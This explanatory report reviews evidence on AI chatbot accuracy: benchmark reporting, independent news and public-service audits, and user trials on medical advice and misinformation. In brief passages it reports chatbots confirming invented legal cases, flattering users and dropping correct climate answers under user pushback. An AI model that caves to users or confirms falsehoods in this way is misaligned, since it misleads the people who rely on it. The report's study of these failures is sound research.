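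Short answers are easier to mark. For Humanity's First Exam, a model from a different company reviewed the answers marked wrong, but not those marked right, and flagged only about 3% as possibly acceptable.

Outsiders can judge such problems only if developers describe their tests. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, criticised OpenAI for failing to do so with GPT-6 Astra. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) used archived copies of the 3 September launch announcement to track changes in its figures. Astra's hallucination rate on an internal OpenAI test was first 4.2%, then 2%, and then 4.2% again by the next day. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra's rate was therefore 66% lower than Sol's by the first and final figures, but 79% lower by the ones in between.

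Reuel and Hardy said that OpenAI's technical report gave "barely any details about the evaluation" and omitted even the number of test items. The margin of error depends on that number. With 100 items, a rate of 4.2% would have a margin of about four percentage points either way, too wide to distinguish it from 2%. With 2,000 items, the margin would be less than one point. Reuel and Hardy also suggested that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers for marketing.

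An OpenAI spokesperson replied that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the model version and test set-up, and that the company had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, told Fortune that late changes are not unusual, but that companies should report what they changed. OpenAI's explanation is plausible for the shifting figures, but it does not address the missing documentation. The gap of about eight points between Astra and Sol is probably too large to be noise. If the noise is a few points, a rate of 2% or 4% is too imprecise to show how often errors occur even on this test.

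### What the tests do not measure

Counts of false claims miss harmful omissions, such as those States United found in answers about voter registration. A test that grades answers against a list of criteria, like HealthBench, can catch these omissions, but someone has to write the list for each question.

Fixed tests also favour facts that stay the same, because a changing fact would soon make the answer key wrong. SimpleQA includes only questions whose answers should not change over time. HalluHard draws on research papers published up to 2023 and medical guidelines from before that year. Fan and colleagues treat outdated information as a separate problem from hallucination. In the original AA-Omniscience, fewer than 2% of questions concerned information first available in 2025. Yet out-of-date answers are a particular danger with election deadlines, drug recalls and benefit rules, which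 change often.

The published sample questions for AA-Omniscience, HalluHard and Humanity's First Exam are in English. Results may be worse in languages with less training text and fewer reliable pages to retrieve, and English scores don't measure how much worse.

High scores often belong to versions that most people do not use. *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) reports that when the model became generally available, consumers could get it through Google's Ultra subscription, which starts at $99.99 a month in the United States. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it reported the model's best score at any reasoning setting. The setting can make a large difference. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the stricter measure fell from 92.4% at a high setting to 74.3% at a low one.

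Finally, accuracy scores do not measure whether readers believe an answer, which depends partly on how sure the chatbot sounds. Kelly and colleagues used a model to check failed answers for hedging, meaning that the chatbot expressed doubt or offered alternatives. By its count, Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. A second model detected less hedging, but the companies ranked in the same order. The exam scores hedged and confident errors the same, although readers are probably more likely to check a hedged one. But people soon learn to ignore a warning that appears on every answer, so the effect of hedging also depends on how often the chatbot hedges when it is right, which the researchers did not measure.

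## What do independent audits of chatbots find?

Independent audits, which are tests by people who do not work for the developer, fill some of these gaps. Most use the consumer versions of chatbots and ask about news or public services, where the right answer can change overnight. Their results look much worse than the developers' figures, although audits and laboratory tests measure different things. Journalists judged almost half the answers in one 2025 audit to be seriously flawed, and a 2026 audit found factual errors in about 30% of answers. The audits also have weaknesses.

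### Questions about the news

In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI search engine Perplexity. The BBC led the project with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 271 journalists judged 2,709 answers in 14 languages without knowing which chatbot had written them. The journalists called a fault significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

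By that standard, 45% of answers had at least one significant fault. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers, while 20% had significant errors in facts or quotations. Three of the chatbots told at least one broadcaster that Francis was still Pope, although he had died in April, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer.

Gemini raised the overall rate considerably. It had a significant fault in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing, while the other three chatbots averaged about 34%. Excluding quotations, however, Gemini had the lowest rate of significant factual errors, at 14%, and ChatGPT had the highest, at 20%.

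That 20% is very close to the major-error rate OpenAI reported for GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT's free version at the time. The questions and definitions differed, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that the journalists were not unreasonably harsh. GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o on OpenAI's test, so this audit conflicts with later claims of progress partly because it tested an older model.

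The BBC's own results suggest improvement too. In a similar test it ran six months earlier, 51% of answers had a significant fault, compared with 37% in this one. The share with significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%, but the tests covered only 362 and 237 answers, so a change of that size could be chance. The first test used paid versions of three of the chatbots and the second used free ones, which may hide some progress. But the second test probably included fewer fast-moving stories, which would make it easier.

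In May 2026, Forum AI released a larger audit, NewsBench, described in *Introducing NewsBench*. The company put 3,136 prompts on politics, the economy, health care and other subjects to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Language models judged the 12,542 answers and found at least one factual error in about 30% of them. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok.

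On financial questions, the errors were often small, such as a share price wrong by a few dollars or a date off by one day, and readers would rarely notice them. Others were large. Gemini reported that premiums for a type of subsidised health insurance in Arkansas were rising by 65% to 67%, when the approved average increase was about 22%.

### Claims already known to be false

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests whether chatbots repeat falsehoods that are already circulating. In each round, its analysts choose ten false claims and test each one on ten or eleven chatbots with three prompts, according to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025). One prompt is neutral, another assumes the claim is true, and the third is a malicious request designed to bypass the chatbot's safeguards. The analysts then record whether the chatbot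 repeated the falsehood, debunked it or gave no real answer.

| Round | Repeated the falsehood | No real answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares the two August rounds, and its headline is correct. But the share of responses that debunked false claims also rose, from 51% to 65%. NewsGuard's monthly reports had used a "fail rate" that combined falsehoods and non-answers. By that measure the chatbots improved, with the fail rate dropping from 49% to 35%.

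The largest change was in how often chatbots answered. In 2024 they often declined because the subject was sensitive or their training data ended before the event. A year later they could search the web, and they answered every prompt. The share of non-answers fell by 31 percentage points, while debunks rose by 14 points and falsehoods by 17.

In August 2024 the chatbots repeated a falsehood in 26% of the prompts they answered (18 of every 69). If they had also answered the prompts they declined, with the same error rate, the overall rate would have risen from 18% to 26%, about half of the actual increase. The rest may have occurred because the prompts they used to decline were harder, their searches turned up unreliable pages, or the false claims chosen in August 2025 were more convincing.

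Whether this leaves users better off depends on how much worse a falsehood is than no answer. If a debunk earns one point and a falsehood loses one, the chatbots' score fell only slightly, from 33 in August 2024 to 30 in August 2025. If a falsehood loses three points, as in Kalai and colleagues' rule for a 75% confidence threshold, the score fell from −3 to −40.

The comparison also uses data from only two individual months. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports a rate of 20%, a month before the widely reported 35%. Eleven chatbots are unlikely to have become that much worse in a few weeks, so much of the increase probably came from the choice of claims. NewsGuard's *June 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) attributes June's high rate to a surge of breaking news, including the war between Israel and Iran.

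The rate averaged 28% across the three summer rounds of 2025. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports just over 28% for January 2026, so these rounds show no clear trend. NewsGuard ran the test again in May 2026, but its public summary gives no overall rate.

### Questions about public services and rights

In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested whether language models can answer questions about government services. Its researchers collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the UK government's website, and generated more than 22,000 questions that a citizen might ask, such as how to apply for a benefit. They then compared the models' answers with the official text.

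The models were generally accurate, but every one gave some badly wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, incorrectly answered that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. A parent who believed this could spend money on a needless legal case. The institute's published examples all come from openly available models that companies can run themselves, not from the main consumer chatbots.

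Claude 4.5 Haiku tended to bury the relevant facts in long replies, but accuracy fell when the researchers made models answer more concisely.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked five leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The chatbots were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report from October 2026. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as support for asylum seekers. Full Fact marked the answers on accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, how up to date they were, consistency and civic responsibility.

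The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. But some presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. In a few cases, a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent from one day to another.

### Why audits and laboratory scores disagree

Fewer refusals explain part of NewsGuard's high rates, but the wording of questions probably matters more. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) provides the clearest evidence because it tests the same models with and without a misleading question. For the study, two Stanford University researchers wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from each day's BBC reporting over two weeks in February 2026. The best of the six chatbots got over 95% right.

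The researchers then slightly altered four days' worth of questions about the US and Canada so that each contained a false detail. Four leading models that had scored between 88% and 96% now scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4). Models did not always answer correctly even when they spotted the false detail. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but gave the right answer only 55% of the time.

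Even without a false premise, accuracy dropped by 16 or 17 percentage points when the chatbots had to answer in their own words. A model that gets 93% on multiple choice would then be wrong nearly a quarter of the time, which is much closer to the audits' results.

Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts are adversarial, worded to draw out a false answer. A 35% average could arise, hypothetically, if chatbots failed on 20% of neutral prompts, 25% of leading ones and 60% of malicious ones. Someone asking an honest question would then face a risk of 20% or 25%. The malicious prompts show how useful a chatbot is to someone who wants to produce misinformation and already knows that the claim is false. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends them as a test of models "under the conditions where the stakes are highest". That is a good reason to run them, but including them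 makes the combined rate a poor guide to what ordinary users see.

Users can also push a chatbot into error after it has answered correctly, which a test that marks only the first reply would miss. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) describes a study, backed by University College London and UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, in which all 15 models abandoned accurate answers about climate change after users disputed them.

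Chatbots also have difficulty with recent events. In the EBU and BBC audit, 47% of answers about the death toll from the Myanmar earthquake had a significant fault other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. An earthquake's death toll rises for days, and the old figures stay online beside the new ones. Most questions in laboratory tests with fixed answers are more like the one about the World Cup.

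Still, when the chatbots in the Stanford study found the right report on same-day news, they almost always picked the correct answer. Over 70% of the errors occurred because the search found nothing relevant or the chatbot relied on a related page with different facts.

Audits also often count more kinds of fault than developers' own tests do. The 45% figure in the EBU and BBC audit includes poor sourcing and missing context, which OpenAI's factual error rates leave out. Forum AI found that 90% of answers about the US midterm elections were flawed, but it also counted partisan lean and citations of foreign state media as flaws.

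Audits can also apply a stricter standard for factual errors. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) lists a ChatGPT answer that said the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", when the source had suggested that he lacked "preparation". Journalists have good reason to object to this, but it would harm few readers.

### How far to trust the audits

Five chatbots answering 22 questions daily for 70 days would give Full Fact 7,700 answers, but on only 22 subjects. Asking the same questions every day reveals day-to-day inconsistency, which NewsGuard and Forum AI cannot detect because they collect only one answer to each prompt from each chatbot.

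NewsGuard's scores for individual chatbots are especially uncertain. Euronews (2025) reported that ChatGPT repeated falsehoods in 40% of its answers (12 of 30) in August 2025. If the 30 questions were unrelated, the margin of error would be about 17 points either way, but they concern only ten claims, so the true margin is probably wider.

The grader models are another source of error. Forum AI's experts, who included former Cabinet officials, economists and journalists, defined a good answer. The company then adjusted the models until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time. If that figure applies to factual errors, the true share of faulty answers could be as low as 16% if the models were too strict, or as high as 44% if they were too lenient. If the company measured agreement on the same answers it used to adjust the models, agreement on new answers may be lower.

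The EBU and BBC used journalists as judges, and the broadcasters rechecked every fault marked as significant. Rechecking removes false alarms but does not catch errors the journalists missed. When the BBC published its first round, The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study* suggested adding independent reviewers and measuring how often people make similar mistakes. The second round still did not compare the chatbots' error rates with people's.

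The wording of the EBU and BBC prompts may have caused some of the faults. Each prompt began by asking the chatbot to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, which few users would do. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. This was bad reasoning, but an ordinary user would not have directed Perplexity to that website.

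All these audits age quickly. The EBU and BBC tested GPT-4o, which was already out of date when the results appeared. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) lists ChatGPT-5.2 in its May 2026 round, but OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default that month.

Most of the auditors also have something to gain from bad results. NewsGuard and Forum AI sell expertise in the problems they measure, and AI companies are natural customers. The broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences and want more control over how AI companies use their work. The EBU was also pressing regulators to act, according to Advanced Television's *Study* (2025).

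These interests may affect which number an auditor puts in the headline, as NewsGuard's "nearly doubles" shows, but they do not make the findings false. Outsiders can check some audits more easily than others. The Open Data Institute released its code and data, and Full Fact published its questions and the models' answers, but Forum AI's grading technology is proprietary.

The companies replied in most detail to a July 2026 experiment by NewsGuard and the American public broadcaster NPR. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that six chatbots debunked false stories roughly three-quarters of the time. The researchers asked neutral and leading questions but used no malicious prompts.

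NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines, a comparison most audits lack. The chatbots left a falsehood unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, though AI summaries above the results did so more often. Chatbots can therefore have a high error rate and still be better than what people would otherwise use, at least for questions like these.

Google disagreed with the method, telling NPR that such queries are "rare" and that many of the supposed failures contained useful context and links. Microsoft said it encourages users to check sources, and OpenAI pointed to its published rules that its models should rely on evidence from reliable sources. Anthropic said it designs Claude to note when claims are disputed and welcomes independent feedback. Meta said it builds protections into every stage of development and that "this work will never be done".

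Google is right that a test of chosen falsehoods cannot show how often chatbots make errors in ordinary use. That objection is much weaker against the EBU and BBC, who took their questions from real searches and did not select them for difficulty. The point about useful context is also less convincing than it sounds, because in one answer Meta AI treated a fabricated news story as real and expressed no doubt until the sixth paragraph, which many readers would never reach.

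Google had updated some of the failed responses by the time it replied, and the queries that NPR sent to Microsoft no longer produced an AI summary. These changes help people who ask the same questions, but repeating the test with those questions would show progress even if the systems handled new falsehoods no better.

### Which findings recur

The ranking of chatbots changes from one audit to the next:

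| Chatbot | EBU and BBC, 2025: significant factual error | NewsGuard, August 2025: repeated a falsehood | Forum AI, 2026: any factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 20% | 40% | 9% |
| Claude | not tested | 10% | 41% |
| Gemini | 14% | 17% | 25% |
| Copilot | 18% | about 35% | not tested |
| Perplexity | 16% | 47% | not tested |

Claude ranked best of the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested but nearly worst of the four Forum AI tested, while ChatGPT ranked better in Forum AI's audit than in NewsGuard's. New versions of the chatbots may explain some of this, but the tasks also differed. A chatbot can be good at rejecting well-known falsehoods and still get dates and figures wrong, so no single audit is a sound basis for choosing the most accurate one.

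The types of error are more consistent. Chatbots often present a rule or fact as applying more widely than it does, as Full Fact found with rules that differ across the UK. In the Open Data Institute's test, the Chinese model Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that she could get a maternity grant in Scotland that is not available there. In the BBC's test, ChatGPT gave the number of British bird flu cases as the total for the UK and Europe. The consumer group Which? found that ChatGPT called travel insurance mandatory for visits to Europe's Schengen countries, although only travellers who need a visa must have it. These audits used different questions and judges, so no single audit's method is likely to explain the pattern.

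Outdated answers also appeared in the EBU and BBC audit and in Full Fact's more than a year later. Citations that don't support their claims are another recurring problem. Research from Washington University in St. Louis, cited by NPR, found that the linked sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews. Most of the unsupported claims lacked a citation, and only a small fraction were fabricated.

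Several audits also find that accuracy depends on the language. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025), a NewsGuard audit of seven languages, found more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English. In the Stanford test, average accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89% to 91% for the other five regional news services. The models read Hindi well, but their searches often failed to find the Hindi article and returned an English page on the same broad subject. As a result, one model used an English-language website's figure of 10% for India's share of the world's merchant sailors, while the BBC's Hindi report put it at 7%.

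## What happens to people who rely on wrong answers?

Audits examine a chatbot's answers, but to learn what people do with those answers, researchers have to test real users. The most informative trial so far is about medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each one or two of ten invented medical scenarios. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

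The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the site of the NHS, Britain's public health service.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
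| Model alone: named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model talking to a participant: named one | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Participants: relevant conditions per answer (95% range) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Model alone: chose the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |

Participants in each chatbot group named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases. The control group did significantly better, with odds 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of a little under half. The chatbot groups chose the right course of action in at most 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group. Random guessing would have been right in 20% of cases.

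### Where the right answer got lost

The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the whole scenario, and in about 69% when a participant described it to them. At most 34.5% of participants then wrote down a relevant condition. The rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points when participants described the scenario, and by at least 34 more between the chatbot's reply and the participant's decision.

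Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and more symptoms came up later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

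Participants then had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, which is barely better than picking from the chatbot's list at random.

The error rate e in the earlier formula therefore depends on who supplies the facts as well as on the model. With the same models and scenarios, about 5% of replies missed every relevant condition when the researchers supplied the facts, compared with 31% when ordinary people did.

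Tests without human participants would not have revealed this. The models usually reached the pass mark on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on those questions while the people using it scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios. HalluHard also uses simulated users, so it may have the same weakness.

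In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead doctor, concluded that "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician" and warned that asking a chatbot about symptoms can be dangerous. Individual conversations support the warning, like the one that recommended a dark room. The comparison between groups shows only that chatbot users made no better decisions about where to seek care, not that they made worse ones. The control group also had a strong alternative in the NHS website, which people in many other countries lack.

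The trial took place between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them would also do better. Another randomised trial, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, suggests that a tool's design matters as well as its knowledge. Participants decided how urgently each of several cases needed care, then decided again after consulting either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app. Ada raised their accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%, while ChatGPT left it almost unchanged (54.8% before, 54.2% after). ChatGPT made people too cautious about minor problems, and the share of self-care cases they recognised halved from 16.3% to 8.1%.

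Participants in that trial often kept their own answers when Ada's advice differed, which protected them from some of the chatbot's errors but also meant they missed some of its help. When they had started with the right answer and Ada gave them wrong advice, they kept their answer in 21 of 29 cases. When they had started with a wrong answer and Ada gave them correct advice, they switched in only 37% of cases.

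### Health answers from newer chatbots

The BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* summarises a widely reported audit published in the journal BMJ Open. In February 2025, researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They judged half of the 250 answers to be problematic, meaning that someone who followed them without professional guidance could plausibly choose an ineffective treatment or come to harm. About 50 answers were highly problematic, and 40 of those were replies to open-ended questions. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and declined to answer only twice.

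Like NewsGuard, the researchers wrote questions to draw out false answers, and they chose subjects already prone to misinformation. The chatbots were nearly two years old by the end of 2026, so the 50% figure is a poor estimate of what somebody asking about a sore throat would get today. The finding about open-ended questions may stay relevant longer, because many people ask for advice without giving the chatbot a list of options.

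OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on triage, the task of deciding how urgently a patient needs care. They wrote 60 cases, made 16 versions of each by varying details such as the patient's race and sex, and asked for one of four answers, from "monitor at home" to "go to the emergency department". In 52% of responses about emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

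That percentage comes from 33 of 64 responses, which covered only four cases of two illnesses, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33. In a separate check of 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, ChatGPT Health missed none.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) then ran the 60 cases through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not through ChatGPT Health. With the original wording and the four fixed answers, the models rated 17% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models reply freely, the rate was 50%. When they kept the patient's words but required a single-letter answer,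 it was 21%.

Most of the disagreement is about how to score cautious advice. Every free-text reply counted as a miss told the patient to get seen the same day, and many added that they should go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood test came back high. The graders classified this advice as "24 to 48 hours". A doctor who audited a sample disagreed that the asthma case clearly called for the emergency department. Fraile Navarro and colleagues warn that the models may also have given different advice in different formats, so scoring may not explain the whole gap. Either way, the miss rate varied between 17% and 50% with the format, so it can't be used to determine how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in practice.

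ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line to people who mention suicidal thoughts. Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that, for one such patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses, but in none when they added normal blood-test results to the same case. This finding doesn't depend on the four-letter scale.

The newest models appear to do well on written cases. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports triage accuracy of about 89% for six systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 urological emergencies. No patients took part, so the result, like the models' solo scores in the Oxford trial, doesn't show how well patients would do using the models. About 60% of the free-text answers in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test depended on something the patient still had to check or report.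 Neither triage study tested whether people with symptoms such as chest tightness can follow those instructions correctly.

A chatbot that asks the questions itself might elicit much of what the Oxford participants left out. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a first clinic study of such a chatbot. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons they had set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Google's parent company funded the study, which ran at a single hospital with no comparison group. Zero stops among 98 patients is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 3% of conversations needing to be stopped.

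### Do people notice the errors?

Doctors and patients don't see the same faults in an answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026), five doctors and ten laypeople rated chatbots' replies to medical questions. The doctors' ratings differed clearly between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while the laypeople liked all three about equally. The ChatGPT answers that doctors rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. Ten laypeople are too few to support firm conclusions about the public, but if most patients are like them, competition for users puts little pressure on companies to make medical answers more accurate.

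In principle, people can catch a chatbot's wrong answers by checking them. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested whether they do. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong, in random order. One question asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. Participants could search the web or consult other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

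Whether participants checked an answer depended mostly on the person and little on the question. Of the participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 opened them for none. Hardly anyone followed the links in the chatbot's answer, which accounted for only 1% of the ordinary pages visited. Participants who trusted chatbots more were more likely to ask the same chatbot follow-up questions and less likely to look elsewhere. A one-standard-deviation increase in trust raised the odds of a correct final answer by about 70% when the chatbot was right and cut them by about 30% when it was wrong. People who felt familiar with the subject also did worse when the chatbot was wrong.

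Opening more web pages did not make participants more accurate, probably partly because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which search results conflict. They had planned to use questions that earlier chatbots had failed, but found that current models could answer most of them. Participants who used other AI tools more were more accurate overall, but the same person was no more accurate on the questions where they used those tools most. Careful people may just be more likely to consult other AI tools.

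Half the participants got the chatbot's answers in a warm style, which opened with "Amazing question!" and included emojis. When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant agreed with it. The margin of error is wide, ranging from an increase of less than 10% to an almost fourfold increase. Warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people got right. The result gives developers a reason to test whether friendly styles make people more likely to accept wrong answers, but it isn't strong enough to show how much harm those styles do.

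The evidence that better labelling helps is modest. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This*, showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with a confidence label or percentage, some with sources and some with nothing. The labels and sources had a small effect on how accurate people thought an answer was. Unsurprisingly, the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. On medical questions, people were sceptical whatever the label.

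Interviews with eight users suggest one reason confidence labels do so little. Some took "85%" as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked, so she didn't need to. That reading would make an error more dangerous. The experiment measured impressions of single answers, so it can't show whether months of reliable labels would teach people when to check.

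### When a chatbot corrects a false belief

The persuasiveness that makes a wrong answer dangerous can also work in favour of the truth. In an experiment that Thomas Costello and colleagues published in 2024, people explained why they believed a conspiracy theory, and a chatbot replied to their particular reasons with evidence against them. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, put the resulting fall in belief at 22% and describe it as durable. In follow-up work, the effect disappeared when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without offering any counter-evidence. Facts did the persuading, in other words, which is encouraging as long as the facts are real. (Whether chatbots can also shift votes is a separate question.)

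A person can lose one false belief without getting better at spotting the next. Rani and colleagues followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news headlines and pictures were real or fake, first alone, then with a chatbot's help, then alone again on new items. The chatbot raised accuracy by 21% while it was available, but by the fourth week, participants' unaided accuracy after using it was 15.3% lower than at the start, mostly because they missed more fakes. The test favoured the chatbot, because the researchers had removed the six of 55 items that it got wrong. The size of the decline is very uncertain, because only 67 people took part and each judged four new items at a time.

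A much larger experiment had similar results. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) showed about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore genuine photographs with false captions. Some participants then worked through the evidence with a chatbot that asked them questions, while others got a written explanation, a set of links or nothing. The chatbot produced the largest immediate improvement in telling true claims from false ones, but the improvement was tiny. A randomly chosen chatbot user would have done better than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 53% of the time. All three forms of help made people slightly less willing to share false claims.

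A week later, no group kept an advantage, and the chatbot group had declined relative to people who got no help, most sharply in India and Singapore. Jaidka and colleagues suspect that a conversation builds trust in the chatbot's verdict without giving people practice in reaching their own. Their result doesn't refute Costello's, because he targeted a belief that each person already held and could defend, whereas most of Jaidka's participants presumably had no prior opinion about a photograph of the Singaporean president. A chatbot that gives good evidence may change someone's mind for months without making that person better at judging the next claim.

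### Documented cases

Researchers rarely let anyone come to real harm in experiments, so most evidence of actual losses comes from individual cases. A case is stronger evidence when the record shows what the chatbot wrote, that somebody relied on it, and what they lost as a result.

Court filings are the best documented on all three counts, because a judge can look up a citation and find that the case doesn't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023, lawyers suing an airline submitted a brief citing several court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were. Yazan and colleagues' more trusting participants made the same mistake of checking a chatbot by asking it again. The judge fined the lawyers $5,000. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about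 invented material of this kind, which had passed 500 entries by November 2025.

The best-known medical case involved a severe injury, but it is weaker evidence about the chatbot. Illingworth's *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet and read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace it. He ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months, then arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, compared with a normal maximum of 7.3, and he spent three weeks in hospital.

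The doctors who published the case in 2025 never saw his conversation. ChatGPT may have recommended eating bromide, or it may have correctly said that bromide can replace chloride in uses such as cleaning, without asking what he wanted it for. If the second explanation is right, the failure was like those in the Oxford trial, where the chatbot lacked a fact that the user didn't think to mention. When Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, none repeated the mistake, although he thought their answers left out too much.

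False statements about named people are easy to document, but it is hard to show that they caused a loss. In 2025 a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, complained to his country's data protection authority that ChatGPT had described him as the convicted murderer of two of his children. The story was false, but it included his real home town. A screenshot is enough to show what such an answer contained. It is much harder to show that an employer or neighbour read it and believed it, and that affects who can win compensation.

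### From cases to rates

These cases don't show how often such harm happens. Pew's February survey suggests that roughly 50 million American adults ask chatbots for medical advice. If one in 100,000 of them came to serious harm in a year, there would be 500 victims, and if one in 1,000 did, there would be 50,000. A handful of published case reports is compatible with either figure, because doctors write up unusual cases, such as bromide poisoning. They probably wouldn't write up a patient who waited two days too long to get help for appendicitis, and that patient may never mention the chatbot.

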